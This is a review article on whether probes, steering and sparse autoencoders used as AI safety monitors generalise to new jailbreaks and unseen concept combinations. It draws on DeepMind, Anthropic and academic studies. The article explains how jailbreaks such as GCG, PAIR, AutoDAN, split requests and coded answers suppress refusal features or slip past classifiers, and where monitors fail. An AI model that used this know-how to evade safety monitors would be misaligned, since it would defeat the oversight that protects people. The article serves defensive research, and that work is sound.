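# Do interpretability-based safety methods generalise to new combinations of concepts and novel jailbreaks?

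## Probes, steering and unseen failures

Interpretability-based safety methods protect a language model by working on its internal computations, either alongside its text or instead of it. Some read those computations to detect misuse, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Others change the computations while the model runs, so that it refuses or answers differently. Developers fit these methods to examples they already have, but people keep inventing new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent. A method's value therefore depends largely on how well it handles inputs that nobody had collected when its developers built it.

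Safety training itself has the same difficulty. In the best-known account of why, *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes: competing objectives, where a model's capabilities conflict with its safety goals, and mismatched generalisation, where safety training fails to extend to a domain in which the model already has capabilities. A model learns languages, formats and styles from an enormous body of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples, so it can follow some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. Attacks they designed around these causes succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both now long out of date, on every prompt in a collection of unsafe requests from the models' own red-teaming sets. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the account as a prominent hypothesis that needs refining,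 and researchers were still using it in 2026.

Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the underlying model, and that larger models alone would not close the gap between the two. This is one reason to look inside the model. If a model can follow a disguised request, its internal state should contain some trace of what the user is asking for, and a detector might find it. But the detector also learns from a limited set of examples, so it can fail on requests unlike them.

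Developers already use such detectors on real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the misuse detectors Google DeepMind runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a defence in which a small classifier of the same general type monitors every exchange as the model writes.

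### What the methods read and change

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector of d numbers. *VIAS* (2026) explains that each layer reads from this vector and writes back to it, so an edit at one layer changes the input to later layers and, in the end, which token comes next. The model computes new activations for every prompt, using weights that stay fixed after training.

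A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions. A direction w is a list of d numbers, like the activation x. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single score, called the dot product and written w·x. The score increases as the activation points further in that direction. If the score tracks the presence of one concept, such as French text, w is a concept direction.

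A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled activations to detect a property such as harmful intent. The simplest version in common use is the mean-pooled linear probe. For a prompt S of n tokens, with activations x₁ to xₙ at one chosen layer, Kramár and colleagues write its score as

f(S) = (1/n) · (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

where w is the direction the probe has learned. The probe adds a learned constant b, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function σ, and flags the prompt if σ(f(S) + b) exceeds a threshold τ. Training adjusts w and b until these outputs agree with the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the language model untouched. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the probe costs very little to run, whereas a second language model reading every prompt can double the bill. The choice of layers and tokens, and of a way to pool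 them into one score, is the probe's readout. Averaging is only one option, and in a long prompt it can drown a short harmful passage.

There is a way to get a direction without any training. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, define the difference-in-means direction as

v = (mean activation of positive examples) − (mean activation of negative examples)

Only the positive examples contain the concept. A dot product with v serves as a detector, just as one with w does. But v also includes any other average difference between the two sets, so if all the positive examples are longer, v partly measures length. Researchers therefore often build the examples in pairs that differ in little besides the concept. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the Activation Addition method uses a single such pair, and its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition,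 averages the differences over many.

The same direction can also change behaviour. Steering replaces an activation h, while the model runs, with

h ← h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. *PERSONA* (2026) applies this to personality: v is the mean activation of responses that express a trait minus that of responses that suppress it, a positive α strengthens the trait in the model's answers, and a negative α weakens it. The arithmetic is easy to follow in an imaginary model with only two numbers per activation. Suppose formal letters average (3, 1) and casual ones (1, 1), so that v = (2, 0). A new activation (1, 2) has a dot product of 2 with v. One step with α = 1 turns it into (3, 2), and the dot product rises to 6.

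A higher score does not guarantee a useful change in the text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes detect correlations in activations rather than causes of behaviour, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept may have little effect when a developer steers along it. Strong steering can also damage the rest of the answer. To account for this risk, Wu and colleagues have a language model rate each steered answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. They then take the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

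A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in which each feature has its own direction. It learns the dictionary by reconstructing unlabelled activations while keeping most features switched off. Researchers attach descriptions to the features afterwards. A developer can then monitor or steer with a single feature, or write rules that combine several. These uses work best if the model's representation is additive, meaning that the activation for a combination of concepts is the sum of one component per concept.

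### Five kinds of novelty

"Unseen" can mean different things, and a junk-mail filter can illustrate each. Suppose the filter was trained on short advertisements for watches and ordinary mail that people wanted.

The mildest change is a new topic or format. For example, the filter might have to classify an advertisement for garden furniture, or one in the middle of a forty-page newsletter. The message is still junk for the same reason as before. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they differ in source or kind from the training examples. The term also covers every other change in this list, so "works out of distribution" is a weak claim unless researchers specify what changed.

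The filter may also receive new combinations of known concepts. Its training data contained advertisements and personal letters, for example, but no advertisements written as personal letters. Compositional generalisation means correctly handling a new combination of concepts that each appeared in training.

A new attack family, meaning a group of jailbreaks that share one tactic, requires a safety method to generalise further. Similarly, if spammers who always disguised their advertisements as prize announcements start disguising them as invoices, what a spam filter has learned about prizes may not help it catch the fake invoices.

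Sometimes the concept itself is absent from training. If a filter's only examples of junk mail are advertisements, it can't recognise a chain letter that sells nothing by combining concepts it has learned. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can have the same problem. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-format text had one.

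The last case is an attacker who adapts to the defence, like a spammer who runs the same filter at home and rewrites an advertisement until it gets through. A fixed test set cannot fully represent such an attacker, because each attempt depends on how the defence responded to the previous one.

Kramár and colleagues ran tests that correspond to several of these cases, using probes to detect cyber misuse of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, leaving out very long prompts and known jailbreaks. The mean-pooled linear probe missed about 14% of short attack prompts, and 70% when published jailbreaks were applied to those same prompts. It also missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, but much of that failure was due to the averaging, and other readouts with the same training data did far better.

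Their "adaptive red teaming" is a less demanding test of adaptation than its name suggests. The team first built a procedure in which an attacking model revised its prompts in response to feedback. They found it not significantly better than asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite each harmful prompt once, so they kept the simpler version. The linear probe missed 48% of the rewritten prompts, and a patient attacker who studies a particular probe could do better than a single rewrite. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

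### A compositional split

Researchers test for compositional generalisation with a compositional split, which withholds some combinations from training but includes all of their parts. The smallest such split has two topics and two framings, with one of the four combinations withheld.

| | Framed as an announcement | Framed as a personal letter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | In training (junk) | Withheld for the test (junk) |
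| Family news | In training (wanted) | In training (wanted) |

The filter trains on three of the four combinations of topic and framing and is tested on the fourth, advertising written as a personal letter. It has seen both topics and both framings in training, but not this combination. The rules "flag all advertising" and "flag advertising unless it comes as a personal letter" both fit the training data perfectly, but only the first classifies the withheld combination correctly.

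The training data do not determine whether the filter will flag an advertisement written as a personal letter. Let t be 1 for advertising and 0 for family news, let p be 1 for a personal letter and 0 for an announcement, and let the filter flag a message when a·t + b·p + c is above zero. To classify the three training cells correctly, the filter needs a + c to be positive and both c and b + c to be negative. The withheld cell has the score a + b + c, which can be positive or negative under these conditions. With a = 2, b = 0 and c = −1, the score is 1 and the filter flags the message. With a = 2, b = −3 and c = −1, the filter handles all the training mail just as well, but the score is −2 and the advertisement gets through. Which rule a developer gets depends on the training procedure and on how the activations encode topic and framing. More examples from the same three cells would not rule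 out either rule.

Larger tables work the same way. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), a study of images, pairs each of n values of one concept with exactly k values of the other in training and tests on the remaining n·(n − k) combinations. Ten topics and ten framings with k = 3 would give 30 training cells and 70 test cells. For inputs with more than two concepts, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) grades difficulty by how many attributes a test item shares with the nearest training example, from all but one (easier) to only one (harder). Two studies that report results on "unseen combinations" can therefore have used very different tasks.

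Prompts are messier than images of coloured shapes. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) treat a prompt as a combination of a goal and a framing. For example, describing a treatment as having "90% survival" or "10% mortality" gives the same fact but affects readers differently. They construct pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and pairs that share a framing but differ in goal. Such pairs could be used to fill a table like the one above. They also observe that not every goal can be coherently combined with every framing. Some cells of a language table must therefore stay empty, and the cells that researchers manage to fill may not be typical of the rest.

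Withholding a harmful combination from training, as in the table, tests whether a detector misses it. A detector may also wrongly flag a harmless combination that was not in its training data, and testing for that requires a split that withholds a harmless combination.

Combining jailbreak tactics can make them more effective, but most combinations don't help. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports attack success of 14.3% for single tactics and 71.4% for combined tactics on one open-weight model. These percentages are coarse because they represent one and five of seven harm categories, with 70 prompts in all. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, tested 132 ordered pairs of tactics on 520 prompts and three models. Most pairs did no better than single tactics, but a small fraction beat both of their component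 tactics. It is hard for a defender to know beforehand which pairs these will be.

### Error rates when misuse is rare

A detector's false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) uses the terms miss rate and false alarm rate. A person reviewing the alarms cares about precision, the share of alarms that are true. Precision depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are harmful.

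If 100 of a million prompts are harmful, a detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 0.1% of the rest will produce 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is about 8%. Catching 99 of the harmful prompts instead of 90 would raise precision only to 9%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

The false positive rate in this example is realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its system would have refused 0.05% of production traffic during a month-long trial with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kramár and colleagues found that their simple linear probe flagged 1.05% of ordinary short coding prompts, or about 10,500 per million. When they choose a threshold, they weight false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They give much less weight to false alarms on harmless security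 questions that resemble attacks, because they consider an occasional one acceptable.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. If the system refuses every request the probe flags, each false alarm denies a legitimate user an answer. In a cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a slower and more expensive language model. Kramár and colleagues found that passing on about 8% of cases gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

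The same detector can look excellent or nearly useless depending on the assumed base rate of harmful cases. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a model's misbehaviour, assumes that 8% of cases are harmful. At that rate, the detector in the example would have a precision of about 99%. Even so, none of the monitors in the benchmark met its lenient standard of catching at least three quarters of harmful cases with at least 70% of alarms correct.

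New kinds of input can raise the false negative and false positive rates at the same time, because developers set the detection threshold using data they already have. New attacks are missed if they score below the threshold, and new kinds of harmless traffic are flagged if they score above it. Overall accuracy can hide either problem. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared safety classifiers that reason before they judge with classifiers that answer directly. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but the classifiers that reasoned caught fewer harmful cases at the strict false positive rates that deployment requires, often below 1%.

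## The view that internals reveal attacks never seen in training

According to the optimistic case for detectors that read activations, a jailbreak only works if the model processes the harmful request well enough to answer it. An attacker can present the request as fiction, translate it or surround it with text that looks like noise, but the model's activations must still represent what the user wants at some point before it answers. On this view, the many possible wordings of a request all lead to much the same internal representation, so a detector trained on that representation should also catch wordings that nobody has thought of yet.

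To answer a request, a model has to represent what the request is about, but not that it is harmful. In principle, the model could handle a dangerous chemical synthesis exactly as it handles any other. The view therefore depends on two further claims: that models trained to refuse also compute something like harmfulness, and that a successful jailbreak leaves enough of this computation intact for a detector to read.

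### A refusal feature that attacks suppress

Good evidence supports the first claim. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues proposed that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in activation space, now often called the refusal feature. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2025), Yu, Do and colleagues asked whether jailbreaks work by suppressing this feature. They computed it as the difference between the mean activations for 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions, measured at the last token of the user's turn.

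They then measured how four attacks shifted the activations of 400 harmful requests in three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. GCG searches automatically for a string of tokens to append to the request, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the fourth attack is a fixed set of templates written by people. For each attack, they took the prompts on which it had succeeded and subtracted their mean activation without the attack from their mean activation with it. All four shifts pointed partly away from the refusal feature, much more than chance would explain, so attacks with very different text had made harmful prompts resemble harmless ones in the same way.

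To test whether this shift causes the jailbreak, the team edited activations while the models ran:

h ← h − (r·h)r + m·r

Here r is the refusal feature scaled to length 1. The edit replaces whatever the activation h contains along r with a fixed amount m. With r = (1, 0) and m = 1, for example, the activation (5, 2) becomes (1, 2). If m is the average for harmless prompts, the edit suppresses the refusal feature, which is called ablation. If m is the average for harmful prompts without an attack, the edit restores the feature. Restoring it while the models processed successful jailbreaks stopped nearly all of those jailbreaks from working, and the team noticed no loss in text quality.

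This test is limited evidence of a common mechanism. Steering along the refusal feature controls whether a model refuses, so restoring a high value would probably produce refusals even if an attack had worked in some other way. The match between the shifts is better evidence, but it was only partial. In Llama and Mistral, the cosine similarity between the attack shifts and the reversed refusal feature stayed well below 1, the value for a perfect match. The attacks must therefore have changed the activations in other ways too, which is compatible with evidence that attack families differ internally.

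Yu and colleagues used their finding to build a defence called ReFAT. It fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while suppressing the refusal feature in some of the training passes, so that the model learns to refuse without relying on that feature. The procedure recomputes the feature every four training steps because fine-tuning changes the activations. ReFAT also trains on harmless requests with helpful answers, without altering the activations for those requests. The finished model runs with no edits to its activations. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which each attack obtained a harmful answer, averaged over three automated judges.

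| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| | Ordinary refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| | ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 |
| | Ordinary refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 |
| | ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 7B | Original | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 |
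| | Ordinary refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| | ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 |

ReFAT's training simulates all of these attacks with a single edit to the activations and never runs them, so the gains are evidence that a defence can carry over to attacks it was not trained on. Ordinary refusal training on the same requests helped much less, especially against GCG. On Llama, a method that searches for the most damaging change to the activations reduced GCG's success further than ReFAT did, to 9.1%, but it was weaker against PAIR and needed about ten times as much computation.

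Some GCG prompts still got past the ReFAT version of Llama by leading it to answer in Italian or in very colloquial English. The team had computed the refusal feature from instructions in a different style, and suggests using more varied ones in future. So the feature, which was supposed to be independent of wording, depended partly on the wording of the instructions used to compute it. This resembles the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described in safety training.

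If jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal feature, a detector that reads only this feature will give lower scores to the jailbroken prompts it is meant to catch. A probe can catch them only if signs of harmful intent remain elsewhere in the activations.

### Probes tested on withheld jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that such signs do remain (*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a March 2025 post). They trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, to detect harmful intent. Harmful requests kept that label even when a jailbreak succeeded, so the probes had to detect what the user wanted, whether or not the model would refuse.

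The training set of 4,046 examples combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts in training and withheld two others for the test. They also placed harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the text's words in training or finding synonyms for its key words in the test. The 3,850 test prompts also came from other datasets. The test could therefore reveal both missed attacks and false alarms on new combinations of harmful text and harmless task.

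A dense linear probe, which can use every number in the activation, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the test data. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers were surprised that such a simple method did so well.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.999 can still be unusable when attacks are rare. Suppose 0.1% of harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt and the rest score below them all. The AUROC is then 0.999, but catching even one attack means flagging about 1,000 of every million harmless prompts. AUROC also compares scores only within the test set, so it does not measure how well a threshold chosen on the training data would work on new kinds of prompt.

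The withheld jailbreaks were a modest test of novelty because there were only two and both were already public. One gives the model a persona to play, as several of the training jailbreaks do, so it is closer to a new example of a known family than to a new family. The team did make the test harder by training on the weaker versions of a tactic where they had both weaker and stronger ones.

SAE features also helped the team clean the data used to train the dense probe. In an early version of the data, one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the main experiment. They presume that the probe would otherwise have learned these differences and generalised less well. A developer who overlooks such a shortcut could get a probe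 that performs just as well in training but fails on new attacks.

Smith and colleagues found that probes on SAE features generalised less well than a dense probe, though they had expected the opposite. They reasoned that if harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, a probe restricted to a few features should find those concepts and be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Probes using one SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes using between 5 and 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

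Part of the explanation is that SAEs lose information when they reconstruct an activation. To measure the effect, the researchers trained ordinary linear probes on the reconstructions. These probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations when tested on new prompts of familiar kinds, but 0.048 lower on the out-of-distribution test.

Other comparisons are mixed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could match SAEs even in tasks where SAEs had at first looked promising, such as finding accidental patterns in a dataset. But *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends SAE-based probes over probes on raw activations when computing power is limited at run time.

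Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to DeepMind's interpretation in a public exchange about the post. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise better, so the experiment tests whether classifiers benefit from using fewer concepts and provides little evidence about SAEs. He thinks a fairer test would let people inspect the features and choose which ones the probe may use. He also counts a linear probe as a non-interpretability baseline if developers use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. By that definition, DeepMind's result supports monitoring activations but not the idea that understanding a model makes its monitors more reliable.

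### Linear probes against human red-teamers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested probes on harder attacks and at a false positive rate closer to what a public product needs. The researchers wanted to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while the model was still writing its answer. For each token t, their probe joins the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector xₜ and computes the score zₜ = w·xₜ + b. Two changes to the probe's training mattered a great deal.

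The first change, logit smoothing, averages the scores (the "logits") of 16 consecutive tokens:

sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging scores over a 16-token window prevents one odd token from blocking a whole answer. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 12, the average is −3 and the probe raises no alarm. It does raise an alarm if all sixteen tokens score 2, because an average above zero means the estimated probability of harm is over 50%. In use, the researchers replace the window with a running average, which needs less memory.

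The second change concerns the labels. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token. Imagine two exchanges that begin with the same harmless conversation, after which only one turns harmful. If training counted all tokens equally, it would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared opening, because the same text appears under both labels. Anthropic's loss function therefore gives each token the weight

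qₜ = exp(sₜ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

with the sum running over the scored tokens in the exchange, and multiplies that token's prediction error by qₜ. With smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3, the last token gets about 99.8% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can thus give the innocent opening a low score at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, almost all of the loss comes from the most confident false alarm, which is the error that would interrupt a real user.

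For the main comparison, the team used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, and kept only those from red-teamers whose work had never gone into classifier training. They set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. At that threshold, about 1.4% of the attacks got harmful answers past the probe. The probe did better than the smaller of two language models Anthropic had fine-tuned as classifiers, and almost as well as the larger one, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It did worse without smoothing and weighting, or with fewer layers. The performance of Kramár and colleagues' Gemini probes also depended heavily on the readout.

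The probe also needed very little compute. The team estimates that a probe of this type on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe made different mistakes from the text classifiers, although all were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier worked much better than using either alone, which suggests that the activations supplied information that the text classifier had not used.

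These results support the view more strongly than DeepMind's do, because the attacks came from people whose methods were absent from training. But the exchanges were a fixed set, so nobody could revise an attempt after the probe blocked it. The researchers also cut the test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, which leaves out the very long prompts that can defeat other probes. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, which the WildChat figure doesn't show because most ordinary conversations are not about science.

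Anthropic tested a probe-based system against live red-teamers, who could adapt their attacks, and offered them rewards for breaking it. The system combined a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a Haiku-based classifier that examined only the exchanges the probe had flagged. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, which the team defines as an attack that answers more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight.

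This was the lowest rate of any system in the study, but it rests on one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. An earlier Anthropic system with two text classifiers and no probe had five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, a rate that would have produced one or two in 198,000. With the probe, the new system needed far less compute, and red-teamers found no sign that it was easier to break, but one vulnerability is too few to establish that the probe made it safer. Red-teamers in the bounty programme had found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions on the earlier system either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

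### From known attacks to the next one

Published attacks are a biased sample of possible attacks, because people collected them for working on models without the new defence. Once a developer adds a probe, attackers will keep whatever gets past it, and the attacks in circulation will change. This matters especially for Yu and colleagues' shared mechanism. Every effective jailbreak may have to suppress the refusal feature, or suppressing it may just have been the easiest way into the models that people had attacked so far. We cannot tell which explanation is right from four attacks that all succeeded against models with the same weakness. ReFAT removes some of that weakness, so attacks designed against ReFAT models would be more informative.

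Anthropic has already seen attackers adapt in this way. Its previous generation of classifiers examined prompts and answers separately and did well in red-teaming. Attackers then learned to split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt. These attacks targeted classifiers that read text, but they are a fair test of the reasoning behind activation probes. That reasoning held up in one respect, since split requests often became detectable once the model started to answer, because it had to reassemble the pieces.

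The disguises also made the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined splitting with disguised output. The second attack lowered the score much less than the first, so defenders can't assume that a well-hidden request will get a useless answer. The researchers expect attackers to find disguises that lower accuracy even less.

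Activation monitors still appear to be in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists real-time classifiers among its protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also describes a new cybersecurity rule that lets the model look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks it from doing so in compiled programs, which attackers more often need to do. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, the cyber safeguards start with a probe that screens the activations of all traffic and sends flagged conversations to a language-model classifier.

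The original argument is difficult to apply to a rule like this one. To help with such a request, a model must represent that the user is looking for vulnerabilities and that the program is compiled. It does not have to represent the combination as forbidden, because Anthropic chose to forbid it and could reverse that decision. A probe can learn the rule only from labelled examples, and whether it applies the rule correctly to new cases depends on how it combines the two concepts.

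## The view that probes learn surface patterns

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples. Developers who want to detect harmful intent usually take harmful prompts from one collection, such as AdvBench, and harmless prompts from another, such as Alpaca. The two collections differ in harmfulness, but also in vocabulary, length and sentence form. A probe that relies on any of these other differences will still do very well on held-out prompts from the same collections, because those prompts differ in the same ways. On this view, a near-perfect score on held-out prompts shows only that the two collections are easy to tell apart.

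A probe can learn a surface pattern even if the model represents harmfulness clearly. In a simple example, activations have only two numbers. Harmfulness adds 1 to the first, and phrasing the request as a command adds 3 to the second. If all the harmful training prompts are commands and none of the harmless ones are, the harmful prompts have the activation (1, 3) and the harmless ones have (0, 0). The difference-in-means direction is then (1, 3). Harmful prompts score 10 along it and harmless ones score 0, so a threshold of 5 separates them perfectly.

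A harmless command with the activation (0, 3) scores 9 and sets off a false alarm. A harmful request that is not phrased as a command has the activation (1, 0), so it scores 1 and is missed. Using the first number alone would have classified all four kinds of prompt correctly, but the training data gave no reason to prefer it. The same shortcut therefore causes both false alarms and missed attacks, and a test on the original collections reveals neither.

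### Five tests of what probes learn

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for this view in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on seven open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the last layer's activation at the prompt's last token. Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

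They then tested the probes on prompt collections not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On two unseen harmful collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of prompts. Using a larger model did not help. With the same training data, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 42% of AdvBench and the probe on the 70B version caught 17%. On Dolly, an unseen harmless collection, the probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of prompts as harmless, so they usually classified unfamiliar text as harmless whether or not it was.

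This test shows that a probe trained on one pair of collections can be useless on another pair at its default threshold. The probe may still have some ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, because accuracy depends on the threshold and the researchers did not report AUROC for these tests. The choice of training data also mattered a lot. Probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions never caught more than about 15% of the unseen harmful prompts. One possible reason is that they learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, as its name suggests, while AdvBench and Alpaca consist largely of instructions. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

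Next, they asked whether a much simpler classifier could match the probes. Naive Bayes counts how often each word appears in the harmful and harmless training prompts. To classify a new prompt, it adds up

log [ P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless) ]

over the words in the prompt, plus a constant for how common each class is. It has no access to the language model and, when it uses single words, ignores their order. Using single words or pairs of words, it reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar data, and most combinations of collections gave more than 95%.

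Words are therefore enough to separate these collections, but the probes may not use them, since two classifiers can agree on almost every prompt for different reasons. The researchers also compared the two only on familiar data, so we don't know whether word counts would have failed as badly as the probes on AdvBench and HarmBench. To find out what a probe relies on, an experimenter has to change one property of the prompts and see whether the probe's output changes.

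In their third test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The correct label for every rewritten prompt was "harmless". They later had GPT-4o rephrase some of these in a different sentence form. The table gives the percentage of prompts that probes trained with Alpaca classified correctly.

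| Harmful collection | Model | Original prompts | Harmless rewrites | Rewrites, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| | Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| HarmBench | Gemma 3 4B | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| | Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

Across all the collections tested, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless rewrites. This is much stronger evidence than the word-count comparison because it shows that these probes can flag prompts with no harmful content. However, the rewrites were sometimes strange. The instructions to GPT-4o called for replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, and gave "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money", so some of the flagged prompts may have kept traces of the original vocabulary as well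 as the original grammar.

The probes' training data also contained no harmless prompts in this form. It filled only two of the four cells in the table of topics and framings: harmful content in one form and harmless content in another. The probes' mistakes on a third cell show what they learned from that data, but probes trained on all four cells might behave quite differently.

The fourth test, which rephrased only harmless prompts, supports the idea that sentence form caused the false alarms, since accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% once the form changed. But a probe that labels anything unfamiliar as harmless would also score well on this test, and the results on unseen collections suggest that these probes mostly labelled unfamiliar prompts that way. Rephrasing harmful prompts would have been more useful to a defender, because it would have measured how often a change of form alone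 hides a real attack.

The last test used the safe part of the XSTest benchmark, which consists of innocent questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. The alarming words are the obvious explanation, but the test did not include the same questions without them, so it can't separate their effect from that of the question form.

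The probes failed in similar ways when they read the first or middle layer instead of the last, and when logistic regression or a small neural network replaced the original support vector machine. Even probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, reached 94% to 98% on familiar data, as one would expect if simple cues were enough.

### When both classes share the same words

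If a probe takes shortcuts because its training data allow them, better data should help. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest itself, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. For example, "kill" appears in questions about both people and computer processes. Tsatsos withheld one group of prompts at a time, each containing one type of safe prompt and the unsafe prompts that shared its vocabulary.

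On four base models, the probes had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93 on the withheld groups. The best text-only classifier, which counted short character sequences, reached 0.73. The probes therefore used information that simple text statistics did not capture, which contradicts any claim that linear probes on activations can only detect keywords.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller when Tsatsos applied the same probes to OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier, and on Llama the difference was only 0.03. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. These probes seem to respond partly to harm and partly to the appearance of harm. Some of the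 false alarms may be errors in the benchmark, since its labels come from its own moderation process rather than an independent judgement of harm.

The thresholds carried over even less well than the rankings. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes still ranked toxic prompts above harmless ones more often than chance, so the low detection rate alone understates how well they distinguish the two. Poor threshold transfer could also explain part of the collapse that Wang and colleagues observed.

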